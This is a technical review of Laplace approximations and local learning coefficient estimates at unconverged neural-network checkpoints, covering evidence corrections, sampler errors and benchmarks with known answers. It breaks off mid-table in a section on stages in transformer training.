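One can test a Laplace approximation without retraining the network. Its error bars should match the size of the errors on held-out data, and its estimate of the model evidence should be higher for hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of weight decay) that lead to good predictions. An unconverged checkpoint can make both inaccurate, because the approximation centres its Gaussian on the checkpoint and leaves out the slope there.

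### What the missing gradient hides

Keeping the gradient in the Laplace approximation moves the Gaussian's mean by the Newton shift and, when the prior is weak, adds n times ½gᵀH⁻¹g to the log evidence. In the two-weight example at (0.1, 1), with n = 100 data points, this term is 100 × 0.07 = 7 nats. The usual formula omits it and so underestimates the evidence by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100.

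The size of this term depends on the Newton shift relative to the width of the Gaussian. The covariance is the inverse of nH, so the standard deviations are 0.05 in the steep direction and 0.32 in the flat one. The centre is off by 2 standard deviations in the steep direction and 3.2 in the flat one, and the missing term is half the sum of their squares, or 7 nats. The term grows with more data if training stops at the same point. With 10,000 examples, the Gaussian is ten times narrower, so the centre is off by 20 and 32 standard deviations and the missing term is 700 nats.

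An error that was the same for every hyperparameter setting would not affect which one wins, but this error varies with the prior. Let α = 1/s² be the prior precision, which is large when the prior holds the weights close to zero. If the weights w stay fixed, the part of the log evidence that depends on α is

−½[α‖w‖² + log det(nG/α + I)],

with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of H. It is largest when

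α‖w‖² = Σᵢ nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + α),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. Each direction that the data determine well adds nearly 1 to the right-hand side, and each flat direction adds almost nothing. The best α is therefore roughly the number of well-determined directions divided by the squared length of the weights.

Weights that have not decayed from their initial values can distort this ratio. Suppose the data determine one weight well, with nh = 400 and a best value of 1, while a second weight has no effect on the training loss and still has its initial value of 10. The formula then gives α ≈ 1/101. At the minimum of the regularised loss, the second weight is zero and α is about 1. The prior variance estimated at the unfinished checkpoint is therefore about 100 times too large, and the standard deviation of the second weight is 10 instead of 1. If that weight matters for a new input, the error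 bar there is ten times too wide. Weight decay would eventually shrink the weight to zero, but with a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 10⁻⁴, plain gradient descent needs 100,000 steps to reduce it to 37% of its initial value.

### A correction that did not help during training

Immer and colleagues derived the corrected evidence for use while the network is still training. Their algorithm trains the weights as usual, but every few epochs it pauses to adjust hyperparameters, including a separate prior precision for each layer, by following the gradient of the log evidence. On image datasets, they made 100 adjustments every ten epochs. Most of these happen long before the weights settle, when the correction should matter most, but Immer and colleagues found that it did not help and left it out.

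The uncorrected algorithm often worked well. With it, a residual network reached 86.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.7% for a baseline using published hyperparameters. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the log-probability given to the correct answer, was 0.60 rather than 1.06, where lower is better. When Immer and colleagues ranked about 40 architectures by their final evidence, the rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On small regression datasets, the results were comparable to or better than cross-validation in six of eight cases. The worst failure was on a dataset about yachts, where the version with the full Gauss-Newton matrix had an NLL of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for a Laplace approximation tuned by cross-validation.

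Immer and colleagues believe the correction failed because it changes the network's weights in an unwanted way, equivalent to taking a full Newton step, which typically diverges. But their algorithm uses the evidence only to update hyperparameters. It trains the weights in a separate step, on the ordinary regularised loss, so the correction cannot change them directly.

It can do so indirectly, through weight decay. Maximising the corrected evidence replaces ‖w‖² in the condition for α with the squared length of the shifted weights. In the example with a leftover weight, this raises the best α from about 0.01 to 1, so the next epoch trains with 100 times as much weight decay. The change is right in that example because the loss is quadratic. In a real network early in training, the Newton shift and the new weight decay may both be badly wrong.

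Immer and colleagues also found that the damping used in earlier Laplace methods based on K-FAC did harm. Those methods added √α to the diagonal of each of K-FAC's two small matrices, which introduces cross terms when the matrices are multiplied. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 76.4% and the log evidence per example from −0.97 to −4.23. Adding α to the eigenvalues of the product instead avoids the distortion without extra computation. The prior then acts as damping with ρ = α/n. With influence functions, one can choose ρ to reflect the length of training, but here ρ must also serve as the prior.

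### Linearising the network after training

Antorán and colleagues studied the case in which training is over and nobody wants to retrain. They used the linearised Laplace method, which replaces the network f near the checkpoint w with

h(v, x) = f(w, x) + J(x)(v − w),

where v is the new set of weights and J(x) contains the first derivatives of the outputs for input x. Because h is linear in v, the Hessian of its regularised loss at the checkpoint is exactly nG + αI. The variance of the output at x is

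J(x)(nG + αI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ,

and the method places these error bars around the network's own prediction, f(w, x).

An unconverged checkpoint w, where the regularised loss has a nonzero gradient, is still not an optimum after the network is linearised. At v = w, the network and its linear version have the same outputs and first derivatives, so their losses have the same gradient. But the linearised loss is convex, and with a positive α it has exactly one minimum, v*, which one can look for without changing the network.

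The usual evidence formula and the repaired one differ only in the weights inside the norm:

- usual: −½[α‖w‖² + log det(nG/α + I)] + constant
- repaired: −½[α‖v*‖² + log det(nG/α + I)] + constant

Since v* depends on α, Antorán and colleagues alternated between solving the linear problem for v* and maximising the evidence over α until both converged. They computed G once, at the checkpoint, and found that recomputing it at v* made almost no difference.

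For squared error, v* is the checkpoint plus the Newton shift computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The repair uses the same shift that Immer and colleagues rejected. The shift is exact here because the linear model's loss is quadratic. A new value of α also does not affect the network's training.

In a one-dimensional toy problem with a network of 2,600 weights, the usual formula gave error bars wider than the standard deviation of the targets, so they were less informative than quoting the overall spread of the data and ignoring the input. The repaired formula gave much narrower bars that followed the data.

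### Results by architecture

The larger tests compared negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. For a given network, every version of the approximation has the same central prediction, so differences in NLL come from the error bars. The U-Net reconstructs images from a few noisy projections, and its scores can be negative because they involve probability densities. The transformer classifies handwritten digits given as sets of points, and the other networks classify images. FixUp is a way of training residual networks without normalisation layers.

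| Network | Checkpoint weights, one prior | Checkpoint weights, prior per layer | Linear optimum, one prior | Linear optimum, prior per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| CNN | 0.253 | 0.205 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| ResNet | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Pre-ResNet | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| ResNet with FixUp | 0.153 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
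| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| ResNet-50 with FixUp | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.128 | 0.096 |

The first five networks have about 46,000 weights, few enough to compute G exactly. The two ResNet-50s, which classify CIFAR-10 images, have about 23 million and use the K-FAC approximation. For the small ResNet with one prior, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct digit rose from 78% to 98%. The transformer is the exception, since a separate prior for each layer was enough to fix its error bars and solving the linear problem didn't improve them further.

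The classification results don't include a baseline score for the network's own probabilities, without error bars. The usual formula made the error bars far too wide, so almost any method that narrowed them would have improved the score. The U-Net results are better evidence that the repaired error bars are informative. The U-Net's weights were so large that the usual formula drove most of the prior precisions towards zero on all ten test images. After the repair, the pixels with wide error bars matched the pixels with large reconstruction errors much more closely.

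The repair also has a convergence problem. For a network with normalisation in every layer except a dense final one, f(w, x) equals J(x)w, so the linear model simplifies to J(x)v. The full and simplified forms should give the same answer, but on the CNN with one prior they scored 0.073 and 0.025. When the search for v* in the full form started from the network's weights instead of from zero, the score was 0.211, close to the uncorrected formula's 0.253. The linear problem has only one minimum for a given α, so some of these searches probably stopped before reaching it. The table uses the simplified form, which Antorán and colleagues found easier to optimise. They suspect this is also why it scored better for FixUp networks, where the two forms aren't equivalent, but they haven't shown it.

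Solving the linear problem is also expensive. The small networks trained for 90 epochs, and the search for v* took another 100.

Training the network for longer did not remove the need for the repair. Antorán and colleagues compared the two formulas at several stages of training, with batch normalisation and with FixUp. In both cases, the formulas' predictive distributions moved further apart as training went on. This is less surprising with batch normalisation, since the regularised loss has no minimum. With FixUp the loss can have a minimum, but a network that reached it would be at the optimum only for the weight decay used in training. Using the evidence to select a different α moves the minimum away from the checkpoint.

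### Error bars that depend on an arbitrary scale

Normalisation causes a second problem. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by k leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the derivatives with respect to those weights by k. In a model with one such weight, the variance of the output becomes

(J²/k²)/(nh/k² + α) = J²/(nh + αk²),

where J and h are the values at k = 1. With J = nh = α = 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.10 at k = 10. The same function thus has error bars that differ sevenfold. The value of k that training reaches depends on the step size, the batch size and weight decay, and carries no information about how certain the predictions should be.

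Choosing α by the evidence would remove this dependence if α applied only to the rescaled weights, because the best α would shrink in proportion to 1/k². But if other weights share α, it cannot shrink this way without changing their prior. Antorán and colleagues confirmed this on a small network with layer normalisation, where changing k changed the error bars even after they chose α again. They therefore recommend a separate prior precision for each normalised group of weights, and prove that the error bars then no longer depend on k.

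With a separate α for each group, the uncorrected formula also gives the same error bars for every k, because α‖w‖² stays constant when α shrinks by the right amount. Those error bars can still be wrong. In the table above, a separate prior for each layer improved the small ResNet's uncorrected score only from 0.252 to 0.236. For most of the classifiers, nearly all of the improvement came from using the linear optimum, though the U-Net gained a good deal from both changes.

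*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán's 2024 thesis, adds an alternative, the diagonal g-prior, which sets each weight's prior precision in proportion to the curvature for that weight. Rescaling a group of weights by k divides its curvature by k², so the prior adjusts automatically and only one overall constant remains to be chosen. Antorán also advises against replacing the network's predictions with those of the linear model at v*, because doing so takes more computation and brings little or no benefit.

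### Why tuning during training can still work

If the usual formula fails so badly after training, its success in the algorithm of Immer and colleagues needs explaining. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, studied such methods, which they call online Laplace. For squared error, the evidence with the gradient included is the exact evidence of the linearised network. With E as the regularised loss summed over the data, dropping the gradient term subtracts

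½(∇E)ᵀ(nG + αI)⁻¹∇E,

which cannot be negative because nG + αI has only positive eigenvalues. Online Laplace therefore maximises a lower bound on the corrected evidence.

The two objectives agree at a point where the weights minimise the regularised loss for the current hyperparameters and the hyperparameters maximise the evidence for those weights. There ∇E is zero, so the missing term vanishes. Its derivative with respect to α is also zero, because the term is quadratic in ∇E. Both methods therefore stay at this point and give the ordinary Laplace evidence. David MacKay's original 1992 procedure, which retrains the network after every change of hyperparameters, also stops here.

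The shared stationary points help explain why tuning during training can succeed where tuning afterwards fails. In the online method, the weights keep training under the new weight decay and can catch up with the optimum as it moves, which they cannot do once training has ended. But the result does not guarantee that a run reaches a shared stationary point, because each step that brings the weights closer to the optimum of the current linear model also changes that model.

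Lin and colleagues tested both methods on five small regression datasets from the UCI collection. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 units and no normalisation layers. They trained the networks with full-batch Adam and a decaying step size, and updated the hyperparameters after every step. The distance between the network's weights and the linear model's optimum fell during training, though not quite to zero, and the two sets of weights ended with nearly identical distributions. Networks trained with fixed hyperparameters showed no such agreement.

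Online Laplace had the best or nearly the best test likelihood on all five datasets. The corrected version did about as well on three, but was the worst of all the methods on energy and yacht. Lin and colleagues attribute this to instability. The corrected evidence is a tighter bound, so it leads to larger hyperparameter changes at each step, while the looser, uncorrected bound keeps them small. This explanation fits the algorithm of Immer and colleagues better than one in which the correction changes the weights directly. Repeating the corrected runs with a cap on the hyperparameter steps would test it.

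These experiments avoid several of the obstacles to convergence described earlier, such as sampling noise and normalisation. They show that online tuning can come close to a shared stationary point under favourable conditions, but provide little evidence about a large network trained on small batches for less than one epoch. Most of the gain came from more accurate predictions, so it reflects improved weight decay more than improved error bars.

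The experiments by Lin and colleagues also count against Immer and colleagues' suggestion to use the evidence, instead of validation data, to decide when to stop training. Both versions of the evidence peaked very early, before the test error reached its lowest point, so stopping at the peak would have produced a worse network.

### Pretrained and larger models

Treating pretrained weights as the posterior mode is still common. Edeling and Coveney (2026) do this in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* and drop the gradient term from both the Gaussian and the evidence. They acknowledge that this is an approximation unless the network was trained with weight decay matching the prior, and they assume the weights are close enough to a stationary point. They do not report the gradient at the checkpoint or the error from ignoring it.

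Edeling and Coveney keep only the few directions in which the Gauss-Newton curvature is largest. Along a direction with curvature h, the variance is 1/(βh + α), where β is the weight given to the average loss. The standard posterior for a classifier has β = n, the number of training examples. Edeling and Coveney propose β = 1, so that the Gaussian does not narrow as the dataset grows. For regression, they add directions until the 90% intervals cover at least 90% of the calibration examples. On the Concrete dataset, with a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough. With the standard weighting, the intervals covered only about 60% of the examples even with 50 directions.

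The lower β also makes the missing gradient matter less. In the two-weight example, going from β = 100 to β = 1 widens the standard deviations to 0.5 and 3.2. The Newton shift is then only 0.2 and 0.32 standard deviations, and the missing evidence falls from 7 nats to 0.07. But a smaller β gives the prior more influence. With the same α, going from β = n to β = 1 moves the mode as much as multiplying weight decay by n would, further towards zero and away from the pretrained weights.

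Coverage on the calibration set cannot reveal an error in the centre, because the procedure widens the intervals until they cover enough examples, even if the centre is wrong.

Edeling and Coveney saw the same symptom as Antorán and colleagues. When they used all the weights to choose the prior variance, the weights' large norm made the variance far too large. They solved this by counting only the part of the weights that lies in the retained directions. In the example with a leftover weight, this removes the 10 and gives α ≈ 1, the same as solving the linear problem. This fix does not correct an error along the retained directions.

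Edeling and Coveney tested a language model with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. The unperturbed network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. Sampling weights with β = 1 lowered this count to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard weighting hardly changed it. They were testing sensitivity, and did not expect the sampled weights to improve the predictions of a network they already considered reasonably calibrated.

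For large language models, Edeling and Coveney point to an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA. It fits a Laplace approximation only to the small set of weights added during fine-tuning, and chooses the prior precision by maximising the Laplace evidence. They say this improves calibration and lowers the NLL. Those improvements make the method useful but don't show how much better it would be with the gradient included.

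The largest network here for which anyone compared the two formulas directly is the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation and one prior, the NLL fell from 0.570 to 0.190 with the full linear model, and to 0.112 with the simplified one. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* later applied linearised Laplace to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, and used stochastic gradient descent to solve the linear problems. This method may also stop before it converges. In an analysis of Gaussian processes, a related class of models, the thesis found that most of the remaining error appeared at inputs somewhat away from the training data, but not so far away that the prediction returned to the prior. Reliable error bars are particularly useful at those inputs, but a test set that resembles the training data contains few of them.

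None of these works measures the effect of the missing gradient in a language model. With a method that already computes the leading directions, a partial measurement would take only one more pass over the data, to obtain the full gradient. If gᵢ and wᵢ are the components of the gradient and the weights along direction i, and σᵢ² is its variance, the missing evidence in the retained directions is

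½ Σᵢ σᵢ²(βgᵢ + αwᵢ)².

Each term is half the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the checkpoint and the correct centre of the Gaussian. A large total would show that the zero-gradient assumption had failed. A small total would be weaker evidence that the assumption held, because the sum omits the flat directions, where unfinished training tends to leave the weights furthest from the optimum.

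## Learning-coefficient estimates tested against known answers

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by sampling weights around a checkpoint and measuring how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's loss. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the samples drift toward lower loss and the estimate is too low. It can even be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. A short calculation gives the size of this error. Mathematicians have worked out the true coefficient for a few kinds of network, so researchers can check the estimator on those networks at checkpoints that are at a minimum.

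### The error away from a minimum

Take one direction with slope g and curvature h, and let t be the displacement from the checkpoint. The sampler draws t with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ(gt + ½ht²) − (γ/2)t²).

Let P = nβh + γ. If P is positive, this is a Gaussian with mean −nβg/P and variance 1/P. Averaging gt + ½ht² over it and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

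½nβh/P − ((nβ)²g²/P)(1 − nβh/(2P)).

The first term is what the direction would contribute at a minimum. The second comes from the slope and can only lower the estimate. Without the pull towards the checkpoint (γ = 0), the first term is ½ and the second is nβ times g²/(2h), the loss drop along that direction. The total over d directions is therefore

d/2 − nβ × excess loss.

In the two-weight example, the true learning coefficient is 1 and the excess loss at (0.1, 1) is 0.07. The estimate is 0.3 at nβ = 10 and −6 at nβ = 100.

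The subtraction does not require the loss to be quadratic. Without the pull, a long enough chain samples the same distribution wherever in the basin it starts, so starting at the checkpoint instead of the minimum changes only the loss subtracted at the end.

With the recommended β of 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000 for a million training examples, so an excess loss of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 72. More data makes the error larger unless training also gets closer to the minimum.

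The estimate has a small error even at a minimum of the population loss, because the estimator uses the training loss, whose minimum is at slightly different weights. In a model without degeneracy that can represent the true distribution, the training loss at the population minimum is on average d/(2n) above its own minimum. This makes the estimate too low by a fraction 1/log n, or 7% for a million examples.

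### What a negative estimate means

Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, takes a negative estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) as evidence that the checkpoint is not at a minimum, and expects small or negative values early in training. The network had 20,601 weights and learned to satisfy the heat equation. The sampler used to estimate the LLC computed the loss on the same 256 points at every step, so noise from random batches can't explain the negative values.

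The loss in this study was the squared error in the equation divided by 2σ², where σ is an assumed noise level. A σ of 0.01 often gave negative estimates, so Barajas-Solano used σ = 1, which makes the loss, and any excess loss, 10,000 times smaller. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the estimate can't fall below −nβ times the checkpoint's loss. For one of the trained networks, this limit is roughly −4 at σ = 0.01 and −0.0004 at σ = 1. The larger σ therefore made the estimator almost insensitive to the network's distance from a minimum, without reducing that distance. With σ = 1, the final estimates were about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed tested.

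A positive estimate does not prove that a point is a minimum, since the two-weight example gives 0.3 at a point that is not one. A negative estimate can also occur at a local minimum because, as Lau and colleagues point out, the sampler may leave the basin and reach a region of lower loss. A negative estimate therefore shows only that the sampler found lower loss somewhere, and checking whether it left the basin requires examining its chain.

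### How the pull and the length of the chain change the estimate

Lau and colleagues mention a stronger pull as one remedy for negative estimates, but they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 because a larger value can outweigh the loss. The pull acts as damping, here with ρ = γ/(nβ), so each direction contributes ½h/(h + ρ) to the curvature part of the estimate. This contribution is close to ½ where h is much larger than ρ and close to zero where h is much smaller. The table gives both parts of the estimate for the two-weight example at nβ = 100.

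| γ | Curvature part | Slope part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −7.00 | −6.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −6.96 | −6.01 |
| 10 | 0.74 | −5.75 | −5.01 |
| 100 | 0.45 | −2.79 | −2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

The pull reduces both the error and the quantity being measured. When the pull is very strong, both shrink in proportion to 1/γ, and the estimate is positive only if half the trace of the Hessian exceeds nβ‖g‖². Here half the trace is 2.05 and nβ‖g‖² is 17, so no choice of γ makes the estimate positive.

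The curvature column also shows how much the estimate depends on γ at an exact minimum, where the slope part is zero. Between γ = 10 and γ = 1,000, each tenfold increase lowers the estimate by about 0.3. In a large network whose eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase would remove about the same number of directions. The estimate would then fall linearly in log γ, with no plateau to indicate the right value.

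In practice, the length of the chain can restrict the samples more than γ does. Without the pull, k small steps of size η multiply each direction's contribution, including its slope part, by

1 − exp(−nβhηk).

For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used chains of 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. By the end of the chain, a direction with h = 1 has made 94% of its full contribution, but one with h = 0.01 has made less than 3%. A chain this short has about the same effect as a damping of 0.36, while γ contributes a damping of only 0.0002. Changing γ from 1 to 10 would therefore hardly have affected these estimates, but a longer chain could have changed them a lot. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is far too low.

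### Deep linear networks

The largest tests with known answers use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices without any activation function. Many settings of the weights give the same matrix product, so the minima are highly degenerate. The network w₁w₂ with a target of 0 is a small example. Its loss, ½(w₁w₂)², is zero along both axes. The Hessian is zero at the origin, but the learning coefficient λ is ½ there, as it is everywhere else on the axes.

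In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues compared its values with SGLD estimates for randomly built networks of about 1,000 to 100 million weights. They used each network's own outputs as the labels, without adding noise, so those networks' weights were an exact minimum of both the training loss and the population loss. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values at every size. They were about as accurate when sampling started from weights found by 50,000 steps of SGD.

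Of these comparisons, only the test at trained weights resembles practice, but in large networks, good agreement doesn't show that SGD had reached a minimum. Aoyagi's formula puts the coefficient of a network of width 1,000 and rank 500 at 375,000 or more. With a million examples, an excess loss of 0.05 would lower the estimate by at most 1%. The same excess loss would make the estimate useless for a network with a coefficient of 100.

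The comparison also includes only 54 networks of the largest size, around 100 million weights, against 93 to 100 at each smaller size. Furman and Lau, who report the same experiments, say that computing resources limited the number of runs and that some runs failed because the sampler's values diverged.

Furman and Lau also checked the sampler in small ReLU networks, where the exact value is not known. SGLD's estimates agreed with those of a slower method that uses the full gradient at every step. They then rescaled two neighbouring layers in a way that left the network's outputs, and therefore the true LLC, unchanged. The estimate also stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only because they adjusted the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the known scale factor. That factor is unknown in an ordinary trained network, so one would have to learn the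 adjustment during sampling.

### A benchmark with exact local values

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the global minima of a network, but Lau and colleagues ran their estimator at randomly chosen ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this compared the estimates with a lower bound. Their own benchmark constructs minima whose individual LLCs are known. "Special" minima are the most degenerate in their network, so Aoyagi's formula gives their LLC exactly. "Generic" minima are usually less degenerate, and computing their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. This is feasible only for networks of up to about 10,000 weights, while the special minima cover networks of up to 100 million.

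Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers, with γ fixed at 1 and a million training examples. Their detailed example uses special minima in networks of about 10 million weights. In that example, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes diverged and gave no estimate, so the average over the surviving runs does little to predict the result of a single run. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimisers, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often.

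These advantages did not hold everywhere. In the smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. A sampler's error can therefore depend on how degenerate the minimum is, which is what the estimate is meant to measure. If two checkpoints differ in degeneracy, part of the difference between their estimates may come from the sampler.

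Divergence is to be expected in such networks. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, which is false for deep linear networks with more than one layer. For example, if the loss is w⁴, one step without the noise or the pull takes w to w − 2ηnβw³. Once w² exceeds 1/(ηnβ), each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. A smaller step size raises this threshold but does not remove it.

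When Hitchcock and Hoogland applied the samplers to attention heads in a small language model, too large a step made the RMSProp version fail outright, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number, an error that is harder to notice. The theory requires samples to stay within a bounded neighbourhood, but the Gaussian pull does not confine them to one. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider what determines the region a chain explores to be central to explaining why these samplers work at all.

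### Escaping chains in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the estimator on a network with 18 weights that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. At many of the network's stationary points, the features it represents point towards the corners of a regular polygon. At the 5-gon, for example, it represents five features and ignores the sixth. The paper gives exact learning coefficients for three of these points, including the 5⁺-gon, a variant of the 5-gon with one positive bias.

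| Stationary point | Loss | True LLC | Estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The estimates are between 6% and 17% too high. The true LLC can't exceed half the number of weights, or 9 here, and the estimate for the 5⁺-gon is above this limit. This check works on any network, even when the true value is unknown, but it detects only overestimates.

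At stationary points with higher loss, some chains fell into states with lower loss. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 examples for these estimates, so nβ was about 587. Using their listed losses in the error formula, a chain that started at the 5-gon and settled around the 6-gon would give an estimate of about 8.5 − 587 × 0.0206 = −3.6. The true value at the 5-gon is 7.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues followed 400 training runs, using the same sampler settings throughout. They report that the estimates ranked the stationary points correctly, even though some were negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chains that escape to a lower-loss state could produce the correct order without measuring degeneracy. The higher the loss at which such a chain starts, the more negative its estimate, and in this model the points with higher loss also tend to have lower coefficients.

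For their more careful estimates, Chen and colleagues therefore chose a step size by hand for each group of points, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the points with the highest loss to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the three in the table. Each chain ran for 10,000 steps. Over that many steps, random noise moves the weights about 0.07 along a flat direction at the smallest step size and about 0.7 at the largest. The estimates rose with the step size, from between 0 and 1.0 for the highest-loss points to between 7.7 and 9.9 for the three in the table. Chains that explore less tend to give lower estimates, so the choice of step size partly explains the differences between groups, though it doesn't affect comparisons within a group.

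### Does discarding chains bias the result?

Chen and colleagues ran ten chains at each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They chose the step sizes so that most chains would pass. This rule makes sense at a true minimum, because a chain that leaves the basin no longer measures the LLC at that minimum.

The rule can still introduce bias. Removing chains with low losses raises the average, while reducing the step size until most chains pass tends to lower it, and these effects may not cancel. Some chains that pass might also have escaped if they had run longer.

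At a checkpoint that isn't a minimum, samples with lower loss than the checkpoint belong in the distribution. In the two-weight example with nβ = 10 and no pull, half of all samples have lower loss, so the rule would reject almost every long chain. Those rejections would be a useful warning, but the warning gets weaker as the number of weights grows, because the sample losses then cluster well above the minimum. For a quadratic loss with 100 weights, the true LLC is 50, and the checkpoint's loss can be 39/(nβ) above the minimum before 5% of the samples have lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate would then be about 11, nearly 80% too low, and many chains would still pass. With 18 weights, as in the toy model, an estimate of 4.3 could pass when the true value is 9.

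Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their ResNet-18 experiments. They say that these were rare and that removing them widened the error bars without changing the curves. That may be right for those experiments, but negative estimates are the clearest sign that a checkpoint is not at a minimum. Reporting how many chains failed at each checkpoint, and an average that includes the negative estimates, would preserve this information. The loss trace of each chain would also help, because a sudden drop suggests that the chain escaped, while a steady decline from the first step suggests that training was unfinished at the checkpoint.

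### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network learns to predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. In 2023 experiments, LLC estimates for trained networks were within a factor of two of a theoretical value and grew in proportion to p. The theoretical value was for an idealised network, so the discrepancy could come from an error in the estimates or from a difference between the idealised network and the trained ones.

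Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived an exact formula for networks that square the input to each hidden unit. Each of the K hidden units has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² changes nothing, so one of its 3p dimensions is redundant. For a typical solution in a network that isn't too wide, this gives

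λ = ½K(3p − 1).

The final estimates rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but the number of weights, 3pK, also rises linearly with both. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, which is close to half the number of weights (81,408). Any measure roughly proportional to the size of the network would therefore have passed this test. Cullen and colleagues also caution that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, which would make its true LLC lower than the formula's value.

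The two sets of results differ on how the estimate changes with width. Cullen and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, whereas wider networks had only slightly higher estimates in the 2023 experiments. The architectures differed, so both findings may be correct, but in that case neither confirms the other.

### What a test away from a minimum would need

The exact values in these tests are all for stationary points, most of them minima. Away from stationary points, there is no true LLC to compare an estimate with. The tests therefore show how well a sampler explores a basin when it starts at the bottom, but they give no direct evidence about a language model whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

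They also cover a narrow range of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a deep linear network always equals half the codimension of its set of minima, where the codimension is the dimension of the weight space minus the dimension of that set. The exact values for the toy model and for modular addition have the same form. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the LLC. For the loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, half the codimension is 1, but the LLC is ½. A sampler that does well on deep linear networks might not handle such a minimum.

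One could test the error formula away from a minimum, even though there is no true value there. In a deep linear network with noise-free labels, the lowest possible loss is zero, so the excess loss at every training step equals the loss. One could stop SGD at several points, run the estimator at each, and check whether the estimates fall short of the known coefficient by nβ times the loss. Repeating this with different values of γ and different chain lengths would show how much of the error each hides. Furman and Lau estimated the LLC throughout the training of deep linear networks, but they replaced the labels with the network's current outputs at each checkpoint. This removes the error, as the behavioural loss does, so their estimates don't measure it.

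## Learning-coefficient estimates across training checkpoints

The theory defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) only at a minimum, and an estimate made at a checkpoint elsewhere can be far below zero. Yet estimates along real training runs often form smooth, positive curves whose bends coincide with changes in what the network can do. Something must keep the error small at these checkpoints, and how to interpret the curves depends on what it is.

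### Reading stages from the curve

In the main example, Hoogland and colleagues studied two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained on text from the Pile. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Given a short list of input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, it had to predict the output for a new input.

Researchers looked for stages in training because Bayesian theory predicts them. The free energy of a solution is roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training samples, L is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The posterior favours the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and an LLC of 30. The posterior favours the simpler solution until n reaches about 20,000, then switches to the more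 accurate one. This is only an analogy for a training run, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but it suggests that brief plateaus in the estimated LLC separate one stage from the next.

To find the plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and measured its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the cutoff for a near-zero slope. They found five stages per model in the runs they studied in detail.

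| Model | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases, use of position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
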